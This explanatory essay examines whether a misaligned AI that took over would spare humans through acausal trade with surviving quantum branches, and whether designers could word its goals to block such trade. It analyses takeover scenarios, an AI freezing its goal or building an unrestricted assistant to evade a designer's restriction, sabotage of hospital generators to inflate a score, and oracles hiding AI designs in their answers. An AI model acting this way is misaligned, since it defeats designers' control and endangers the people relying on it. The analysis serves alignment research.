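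Soares's main objection is that the survivors may have far less weight than one in a thousand. Suppose humanity is "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory", meaning that 75 independent quantum events, each with a probability of one half, would all have to go the right way. The branches where they do have a weight of

2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³

If an AI values matter in proportion to its quantity and weights branches in the usual way, N stars in those branches are worth N × 2⁻⁷⁵ stars in its own. It therefore takes 2⁷⁵ stars there, or about 4 × 10²², to match the value of one star in the AI's own branch. Soares takes this to be roughly the number of stars a civilisation from Earth could reach. In that case, the survivors would have to hand over their whole universe to save one star for the others.

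The table shows what happens at other weights if the survivors spend a millionth of their resources and the AI charges no fees. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI up to 4 × 10¹⁴ stars.

| Survivors' weight, relative to the branches where AI took over | Value of the payment to the AI, in stars |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4 million |
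| 2⁻⁷⁵ | a millionth of one star |

Soares says he chose 2⁻⁷⁵ because it is the point where survivors can no longer buy a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. The real figure depends on when the branches separated. If they separated just before a takeover, the survivors are almost the same people as the victims and would badly want to save them, but hardly any branches survive. If they separated fifty years earlier, a few quantum events could change who is born, so 75 coincidences could easily produce a more successful civilisation. But those survivors would be less closely related to the victims and would have many other lost populations to consider. Matolcsi answers that there would also be more survivors to contribute resources, so only the ratio of survivors to lost populations matters.

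Greenblatt and Matolcsi also argue that Soares can't consistently believe the weight is as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ and still think his own work is worthwhile. His birth depended on about one quantum event 35 years ago (Greenblatt guesses at his age). If he believes that he lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion, then branches that differ in one such event must differ in their chance of survival by about that much, which is a trillion times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt admits that the argument is rough. Soares agrees that his choices matter most in worlds where the outcome is still open, but guesses that if Earth is doomed, saving it would now take more than 75 coincidences.

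Even if Greenblatt is right about this, one in ten billion leaves little to trade with. The survivors could get the others a few million stars by offering the AI a millionth of their resources. But even all their resources couldn't compensate the AI for a year's delay. To the AI, their whole universe would be worth only a ten-billionth of a universe, which is less than even Ord's figure for the share of galaxies lost each year.

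### Finding the right AI to pay

The survivors must also work out what the AIs in other branches want. Soares points out that some will want paperclips and others might want giant gold obelisks, and the survivors can't see which AI killed their counterparts. One commenter calculates that if specifying an AI's goals takes 100 bits of information, the survivors would have to give resources to 2¹⁰⁰ different AIs, and the universe doesn't have enough for that many.

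Matolcsi replies that no branch has to pay them all. Each surviving branch can "spin a big quantum wheel" and pay whichever AI comes up. To see why this works, let πᵢ be the share of takeover branches that contain an AI of type *i*, and σᵢ the share of surviving branches where the wheel selects that type. If w_s and w_t are the total weights of the surviving and takeover branches, B is the payment and c is the cost of sparing humanity, then type *i* gains from the deal when

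w_s · σᵢ · B > w_t · πᵢ · c

If the survivors know how common each type of AI is, they can set σᵢ equal to πᵢ. The two shares then cancel, and the number of types no longer matters.

Soares objected that the survivors would not know this and would have to guess which AIs are likely. Their guesses would include a vast number of plausible AIs that hardly any branch contains. He compared the task to working out where every particle is in a box of gas that someone squeezed into one corner long ago. It is easy to invent an arrangement that looks right today, but almost none of these would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If the survivors divide what they offer among 2ᴺ times too many possible AIs, the share for each AI that really exists shrinks by the same factor. Soares thought that N might be 50 or even 1,000.

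In reply, Matolcsi imagined a universe with two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and neither knows which is simulated. Each can give up a planet, and an AI that does so receives ten planets if it is simulated and nothing if it is real. Both should accept, since each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 planets. The real AI therefore gives up its planet even though the aliens never simulated it or anything much like it. By the same reasoning, the survivors don't need to guess correctly as long as the AIs can't tell real worlds from invented ones.

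Soares later withdrew his objection, having decided it was wrong while he and Matolcsi were privately settling the terms of a bet on it. He now says an AI should accept the survivors' offer if it can't find any difference between its own situation and that of the AIs they reward. He still thinks other buyers are more likely than surviving humans to determine what happens to us. For instance, an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and sell the scans to aliens it meets later, who might not treat them well. An AI in another branch might also outbid the survivors by offering to make two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples.

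### Insurance for civilisations

If too few human branches survive to rescue the rest, alien civilisations might help. Greenblatt suggests an insurance pool that includes those that are also about to build AI and don't know how it will go. Each member would devote, say, a thousandth of its resources to rescuing members that failed, provided those members would have done the same for it.

Soares objects that people don't form an insurance pool against cancer with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. He argues that civilisations that think for a while will discover how competent they are, and the competent ones will have no reason to join a pool. Greenblatt replies that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before he began smoking. He imagines planets that put the risk of an AI takeover at 50%, but could each find out by thinking harder whether their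 own risk is 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Every planet would prefer to make the deal before it finds out, and an updateless planet will keep to it afterwards, just as an updateless agent pays Omega.

Soares also expects failures in the pool to be highly correlated. Aligning an AI may be too hard for any civilisation about as capable as ours, in which case almost none of the pool would survive to compensate the rest. Greenblatt thinks that even in the bleakest tenth of the cases where humanity fails, more than 0.1% of similar civilisations would survive. If each survivor gave a thousandth of its resources, each failed civilisation would receive a millionth of a universe, a hundred times Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay. But the thousandfold fee in Soares's summary would more than cancel that margin.

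The two also disagree about what an updateless agent should be willing to ignore. Soares suggests treating such a deal as an offer to pay you for deciding without using some fact X, and accepting if the payment is worth more than being able to use X. You lose very little by ignoring a distant digit of pi. Ignoring how competent you are is harder, because you need that competence to judge the offer. Soares compares this to a contract that is void if you read the fine print.

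James Faville, another commenter, answers that a surviving civilisation would leave the decision about the trade to the aligned AI it had built, which can reason equally well whether its makers were brilliant or lucky. The AI could therefore ignore the facts about how hard alignment is as easily as it could ignore a digit of pi. If the other side did the same, it would value humanity's promise using the chance that humanity seemed to have beforehand, which Faville takes to be about 15%, rather than 2⁻⁷⁵.

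### A quantum coin and a digit of pi

Greenblatt compares the insurance deal to a version of Omega's offer that depends on the twentieth decimal digit of pi, with an even digit replacing tails and an odd digit replacing heads. To someone who doesn't know the digit, a policy of paying still looks worth $4,950.

The digit is 6 in every branch, so no successor receives the $10,000, and every agent who pays is $100 poorer. With a quantum coin, someone in the heads branch does receive the money, so an evidential decision theorist that cares about all the branches descending from Sunday still has a reason to pay after seeing the coin. The same agent has no such reason after looking up the digit. It will pay only if it also ranks policies as if it didn't know the digit, and so counts a benefit in a mathematically impossible world.

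Both kinds of uncertainty apply to humanity's survival. Who is born, who falls ill and where a storm strikes can vary between branches, as the coin does. The difficulty of aligning an AI is a fact about computer science, so it is the same in every branch, like the value of pi. Suppose we put the chance of survival at 50%. If that is entirely due to quantum luck, half the branches survive, and they have as much weight as the branches they want to save. If it is entirely due to our ignorance of computer science, either almost every branch survives or almost none does. If almost none does, an AI that takes over has almost nobody in its sibling branches to trade with, even though everyone had put the chance of survival at 50%. This is why Soares insists that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that 20% of branches succeed.

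People alive now could join Greenblatt's pool before they know the answer, but a misaligned AI may never have been ignorant of it. The AI comes into existence after the branches have separated, and by the time it can consider an offer from another branch, it may already know how hard alignment was and how few of its makers' counterparts survived. The hospital AI's successors can return to a policy their predecessor chose on Sunday, but this AI would have to adopt the viewpoint of an agent more ignorant than it ever was.

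## Whether a goal limited to this branch can be worded to prevent trade

Branches keep splitting while an AI runs. A designer who tells the AI to care only about "this branch" is probably thinking of other branches as ones that separated long ago, but also has to decide what the phrase will cover after the next split. It could cover every branch that descends from the one where the AI started. It could narrow with each split, so that each successor counts only the branch it is in. Or it could specify one future branch in advance. Premise 4, that the restriction makes no difference to the argument, is true of some of these wordings and false of others.

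### Fixing the branch on the day the AI starts

Suppose the designers switch on the hospital AI at noon on Sunday with the goal "make things go well in every branch that descends from this one as it is now". "Now" refers to noon on Sunday, so on Monday evening the goal still covers both outcomes of the coin toss. An updateless successor in the tails branch values paying Omega at $4,950, just as it would without the restriction. If the toss gives the two successors different aims, as with Clippy and Stapley, each still cares about what the other makes, so they can trade.

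The wording does exclude branches that separated before noon on Sunday. Suppose Omega tossed its coin on Saturday, and the company built the same AI in both branches. The AI in the tails branch places no value on anything in the heads branch, so it refuses to pay Omega, no matter how much weight it gives to heads. An AI with this goal would also turn down an offer of planets from human survivors in a branch that separated years ago, unless it suspected it was in one of their simulations.

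It isn't entirely clear from physics which branches had separated by noon. Suppose someone on the Moon tosses a quantum coin half a second before noon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive, so if branching spreads at the speed of light, the hospital hasn't yet branched at noon and both outcomes count as descendants. If we instead describe the whole universe as branching at once, two identical AIs start up at noon in separate branches, and each AI's goal excludes the other's branch. Bacciagaluppi argues that these are two descriptions of the same physical pattern. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) adopts the second, but accepts that quantum theory doesn't define a unique branching structure. The designers would have to choose a convention, although for a coin tossed in the same building the choice would matter for less than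 a millionth of a second.

### Letting "this branch" shrink

The designers could instead write "make things go well in the branch I am in now and whatever grows from it", and have each successor apply those words to the branch it is in. The tails successor then refuses Omega on Monday evening. Neither Clippy nor Stapley has any use for what the other makes, and branches that separated long ago don't count either.

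The difficulty arises on Sunday, when "the branch I am in now" still includes both outcomes. The Sunday AI expects its tails successor to refuse, and that refusal loses an average of $4,950 by the Sunday AI's goal. It would therefore prefer to freeze its goal before the toss, as Wei Dai predicts. Its successors would then behave as if the designers had fixed the branch on Sunday.

Forbidding the AI to edit its own goal wouldn't stop this. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* imagines a selfish agent that writes a second, more powerful AI to look after it. On Sunday the hospital AI could build an assistant whose fixed goal covers both branches and put it in charge of the bank account. By Monday evening the hospital AI in the tails branch would no longer care about the heads branch, but the assistant would still pay Omega.

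If the Sunday AI didn't care how its successors fared, it would have no such motive, but it would also have no reason to order Tuesday's fuel.

### Naming one future branch

On Sunday, designers can't single out one future branch for the AI to care about, because nothing in the AI's past or present can identify it. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) explains why no algorithm could take data about a branch up to one time and return a unique branch at a later time. The same algorithm would also run in every other branch with the same history so far and give the same answer there.

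Some philosophers have hoped that the word "my" could pick out a single future, which an algorithm can't do. On a view that derives from David Lewis, a person is a whole life, and two people with different futures can share the early part of their lives. *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2022) applies this view to a man, Aristotle, who is about to make a measurement. He may know the entire quantum state and still not know which of two Aristotles he is. If he is already one of the two, "my branch" refers to a single future even when he says it before the measurement.

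The usual objection is that the two Aristotles share one body before the measurement. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) compares them to two roads that share a stretch of ground, and argues that neither could refer to his own body as opposed to the other's. The same objection applies to a goal stored once in one machine's memory. Tappenden (2010), in *Varieties of Divergence*, allows that the uncertainty would make sense if the two worlds began alike but never overlapped, as on Wilson's view. Bacciagaluppi again regards the difference between worlds that split and worlds that begin alike as only one of description.

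The designers don't need to settle this dispute, because their wording wouldn't prevent trade even if "my branch" did refer to one future. In *Branching and Uncertainty*, Saunders and Wallace (2008) defend the view that people are uncertain before a split and can't say in advance which branch is theirs. Suppose the Sunday AI is sure that "my branch" means exactly one future but doesn't know which. It will give heads and tails a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying Omega will again be worth $4,950.

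The designers can describe a branch by what will happen in it, for example "the branch where the coin lands heads". Both successors inherit this goal, including the one in the tails branch, which then cares about nothing in its own branch. If Omega asks it for money, it would hand over the hospital's whole budget for a slightly better chance that Omega rewards the heads successor. The heads successor would refuse to pay to benefit the tails branch.

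So on Sunday the designers would know that half of their successors, by branch weight, will have an AI that is indifferent to them. If they described the branch by the results of ten fair tosses, that share would be 1,023 out of 1,024.

This wording stops Clippy and Stapley from trading across Monday's split. Clippy is in the heads branch and wants paperclips only there, so Stapley can't supply anything Clippy values. But the heads branch divides again on Tuesday, and the goal covers both parts, so successors in the two parts could still trade with each other.

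The table assumes that the successors are updateless, can predict one another and don't suspect that they are in a simulation.

| What "this branch" covers | Trade through a predictor | Trade between successors with different values | Trade with branches that separated before the AI existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All descendants of Sunday noon | Survives | Survives | Blocked |
| Each successor's current branch, if the goal stays as written | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
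| Each successor's current branch, if the Sunday AI freezes the goal | Survives | Survives | Blocked |
| The heads branch, named in advance | Survives if tails pays for heads, or between later parts of heads | Blocked, except between later parts of heads | Blocked |

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Armstrong's proposal in *Acausal trade barriers* avoids defining a branch at all. Let p be the number of paperclips and X the event that switches Clippy on, which is almost certain to happen. Clippy maximises

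p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

where the subtracted term is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy had never come on. Stapley's goal gets the same treatment, with its own switch-on event. If both cooperate, each making ten of the item the other wants, Clippy gets ten paperclips. But Stapley can't tell whether Clippy came on, so it would have made them in any case. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that wouldn't otherwise exist:

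both cooperate: p′ ≈ 10 − 10 = 0

both defect: p′ = 1 − 0 = 1

Both AIs therefore defect. One reader objected that this is circular, since whoever writes the utility functions can make the AIs cooperate or defect. The reply was that the formula removes the ten automatically, without anyone having to do it by hand. It takes away whatever an AI gains from a trade of this kind and keeps what the AI achieves directly, which is useful because designers can't list all the possible trades in advance.

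The formula works only if the partner would behave the same way whether or not the AI existed, but a commenter pointed out that some traders might be able to check whether it does. If Stapley makes paperclips only when it has confirmed that Clippy is on, E(p | ¬X) is 0 and cooperation is worth 10 again.

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, adds that his method works against a copy in "the next universe" but fails against one in "the next room", because copies in neighbouring rooms will interact after deciding. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a dangerous case with two AIs that only answer questions. Each hides in its answer the design for a new AI that would reward the other. Anything built from those designs could probably see what both had done, so the subtraction wouldn't prevent the deal.

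### Why siblings get past the subtraction

Sibling branches never interact again, so by Armstrong's test they resemble the next universe. But they share a past, which can also make the formula fail.

Suppose the company switches on a single AI on Sunday, and Monday's toss turns it into Clippy in the heads branch and Stapley in the tails branch. X now happens before the split. If it had failed, there would have been no Stapley either, and nobody in the tails branch would have made paperclips for Clippy. E(p | ¬X) is therefore 0, and with each branch at a weight of one half,

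both cooperate: p′ = 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5

both defect: p′ = 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5

These are the same values as without the subtraction. Stapley doesn't have to check whether Clippy came on, because the same event switched on both of them.

The AI would usually still accept Omega's offer, too. If the AI had never been turned on, Omega would have had no agent to deal with, so there is nothing to subtract and paying is still worth $4,950. The exception is an Omega that would read the program of an AI that never ran and pay the hospital based on what it read. The subtracted term is then 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so paying is worth −$50.

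The formula does work if the company doesn't switch on an AI until after the toss. Clippy and Stapley then have separate switch-on events. If Clippy's had failed, Stapley would still have made its paperclips, so cooperation is worth 5 − 5 = 0 and defection 0.5. Armstrong's formula therefore blocks trade with branches that separated before the AI was switched on, and allows it with those that separate later. A goal fixed at noon on Sunday has the same limit. The formula's advantage is that designers can write it without defining a branch.

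Another commenter wondered whether the formula makes an AI act like a causal decision theorist. The two differ in the case of siblings. A causal decision theorist in the heads branch would defect because it can't affect the tails branch, but Clippy, maximising p′ and reasoning as Stapley does, would cooperate.

### Moving the event to after the split

The designers might try to repair the formula by choosing a later event. Suppose the AI starts on Sunday, but a relay has to close at midnight on Monday for it to keep running. Let X be the event that the relay closes in the heads branch. If the relay doesn't close, Clippy stops but Stapley keeps making paperclips, so cooperation is again worth 0 and defection is worth 0.5. This blocks trade across Monday's split.

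This wording doesn't block trade across Tuesday's split. When the heads branch divides into H₁ and H₂, the successors in both exist because of the same relay, so they can trade with each other. To prevent this, the designers would need the goal to refer to a new event after every split. If the goal changed each time to refer to the latest event, it would cover fewer branches after each split, just as "the branch I am in now" does. The AI would have the same reason to prevent the change, since before each split it prefers 5 to 0.5.

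The designers could remove that motive by giving the AI the midnight version of the goal from the start. But then the AI would also judge its actions on Sunday by that goal, and most of what it achieves before midnight on Monday would not count, because those results would exist even if the relay failed. For example, the contract with the fuel supplier was worth $100 on average. If the hospital's staff can use the fuel without the AI, the formula subtracts the full $100 and the AI has no reason to sign.

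The AI would also have a reason to sabotage the hospital. Say the hospital is worth 8 with the AI running and 5 if the staff manage alone, so the AI scores the difference, 3. On Sunday it could set the generators to lock unless it sends them a signal after midnight on Monday. The hospital would then be worth 0 without the AI, and the AI's score would rise to 8. Nobody would notice as long as the relay closes.

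A reader of Armstrong's post raised similar worries, suggesting that an AI with this goal might replace everyone else who makes paperclips with its own agents, so it could count all the output as its impact. The same reader objected to making an agent's values depend on its existence, citing a character who wants his parents to be safe whether or not he is alive. The defence was that X concerns whether the AI is ever created, not whether it survives. An AI can't sabotage a world where it was never turned on, and it can still care about what happens after its shutdown. A relay that closes on Monday night doesn't provide this protection, because the AI has been active since Sunday.

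Another objection was that the formula only moves the problem of defining "I" into the definition of X. The reply was that events are much easier to define than identity, and that X could be "the button fails to turn on the AI". This is less convincing with branches, because one relay closes in the heads branch and another in the tails branch. The formula works only if Clippy imagines that its own relay fails while Stapley's still closes. The designers must therefore write "the relay in this branch", or foresee the toss and write "the relay in the heads branch".

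The designers would also need a relay failure that doesn't depend on quantum chance. If the relay fails through a quantum accident, it fails in some branches and closes in others, and an AI that adds up paperclips over all the branches already includes both in its total. Learning that it was in a branch where the relay failed wouldn't change that total, so E(p | ¬X) would equal p, and p′ would be 0 whatever the AI did. The designers could, for example, make the heads relay depend on a distant digit of pi that the AI hasn't calculated.

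### Keeping the AI from changing its goal

The shrinking goal blocks all three kinds of trade for as long as it lasts, so the designers might enforce it. The AI would update on which branch it was in, care only about that branch and its future, and be unable to change either behavior.

By Sunday's standards, this costs $4,950 each time Omega makes its offer. The designers lose too, because they have successors in both branches, and the hospital in the heads branch goes without its $10,000. The loss can be far greater, as in the example where Omega's coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. There, an AI that updates saves the world in the heads branch and so condemns branches with a total weight of 0.999. On Sunday, the designers would probably want it to do the opposite.

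The habit would also affect situations that have nothing to do with quantum branches. An AI that always judges by the situation it is in may give in to a blackmailer who predicted that it would. Demski and colleagues note that agents who follow either causal or evidential decision theory can't credibly threaten costly retaliation, the kind of threat that is supposed to prevent war under mutually assured destruction. The designers could tell the AI to update only on quantum events, but it would then have to work out how much of each uncertainty came from quantum randomness and how much from its own ignorance.

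To make the habit last, the designers would have to overcome the AI's reasons for changing it. Demski and colleagues say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Their theorems show when updateless agents won't modify themselves, but they don't cover an agent that updates, and Omega's offer gives such an agent a motive to change. Demski and colleagues also stress that a desirable property is unlikely to tile in isolation, because whatever keeps it in place, such as a ban on self-modification, has to last as well.

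The ban would have to be broad enough to cover editing the goal, persuading the engineers to edit it, and building an assistant with a different goal. It would also have to cover contracts that fine a successor for refusing Omega, which are hard to separate from useful contracts. The fuel contract, for example, also commits the tails successor to a payment it would rather not make, and a court enforces it in the same way.

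A large enough penalty for changing the goal could work instead. If the AI expects n offers like Omega's, avoiding the penalty has to be worth more than n × $4,950 to it. Demski and colleagues' theorems assume a fair environment, but here the designers would deliberately make it unfair by penalizing the AI for rewriting itself even if its outward behaviour stayed the same.

An AI that couldn't think about itself would have no motive to change. According to a commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, this is true of AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser. AIXI considers only computable models of the world, and because it isn't computable itself, none of those models can contain it. A real AI with the same limitation would be poorly suited to running a hospital's power supply, since it wouldn't understand that cutting the power to its own servers would stop it working.

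The AI's motive to freeze its goal depends on how likely it thinks it is to meet predictors such as Omega. If it puts the chance of ever dealing with Omega at one in a million, freezing its goal is worth about half a cent, and the risk of making a mistake while editing itself would deter it. An AI that expects to meet predictors every week has a lot to gain from freezing its goal, so its designers would need much stronger measures to stop it.
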